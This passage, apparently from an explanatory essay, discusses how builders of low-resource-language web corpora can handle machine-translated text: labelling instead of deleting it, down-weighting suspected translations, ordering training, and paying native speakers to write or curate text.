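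In 2025, HPLT 2.0 removed tagged pages during text extraction, before either of its two published versions was produced, so other researchers can't restore or study those pages without going back to the crawls. By contrast, Penedo and colleagues also released a version of FineWeb2 from before the quality filters were applied, which lets others try different filters.

Labelling text instead of deleting it lets whoever trains the model decide what to remove. Labelling takes some computing time, but a wrong label does less damage than a wrong deletion because later users can ignore it. Burchell and colleagues suggest that others could use their text-type labels to filter out machine translations. But the classifier that assigns these labels works only in languages that its underlying model covers. HPLT 3.0, the successor dataset from Oepen and colleagues, has such labels for only 104 of its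 almost 200 languages, so many of the smallest languages have none.

Labelling is much easier when the translator does it. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) offers more than a trillion tokens of openly declared machine translation in 36 languages, as a complement to ordinary web corpora. Nobody needs a detector to recognise text from this collection, as long as later users keep its name attached. A site owner could label a web page the same way if translation services agreed on a standard tag and corpus builders preserved it.

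A compromise is to keep suspected translations but give them less weight. Suppose a corpus has a million documents, 40% of them MT, and the builder counts every document twice except those the 75% detector flags. The machine-translated share of the training text falls modestly, from 40% to 32%, and no document is lost. The repetition is a drawback in a language with very little text, where the model would see the same few thousand pages again and again.

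The order of training may matter more than the weights. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* recommends training on translations first and native text afterwards, but this requires some text that is definitely native, which a web corpus with no record of provenance can't guarantee.

Of the four options, only paying speakers to write adds native text, but it's slow. Writing 1,000 words a day each for 250 days a year, 100 writers would need about 23 years to match the 570 million words of Swahili in FineWeb2. For a language with a few thousand web pages, the same team could write more than those pages contain within months, if the language had that many literate speakers with time to write.

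Paying speakers to write doesn't guarantee a local perspective either. Cahyawijaya and colleagues set the topics when they had speakers of Indonesian languages write paragraphs. To learn what speakers consider worth writing about, researchers would have to let them choose. They would also need to make sure that the writers didn't use a chatbot or translation software to finish faster.

When the budget is limited, it makes sense to pay native speakers to work on the tasks where translation does worst. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* advises developers to translate training examples for tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, and to save native speakers' time for culturally sensitive tasks such as recognising abusive language.

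Speakers of a language can also improve a corpus without writing new text. Native speakers inspected several parts of FineWeb2 for Penedo and colleagues in 2025, and volunteers annotated documents in a related community project, FineWeb-C. In some languages, models trained on FineWeb2 did worse than models trained on corpora built for that language alone, often by native speakers. People who know a language's newspapers, forums and authors can pick trustworthy sites, as the builders of the Basque corpus EusCrawl did.

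For most low-resource languages, the best use of a small budget is probably to delete only the obvious machine translations, label the doubtful text, and pay speakers to build a modest collection of texts with known authors. A few thousand pages would be too few to train a large model but enough to measure how often a detector mistakes native writing for machine translation. Corpus builders need to know this error rate before they let any detector delete text.
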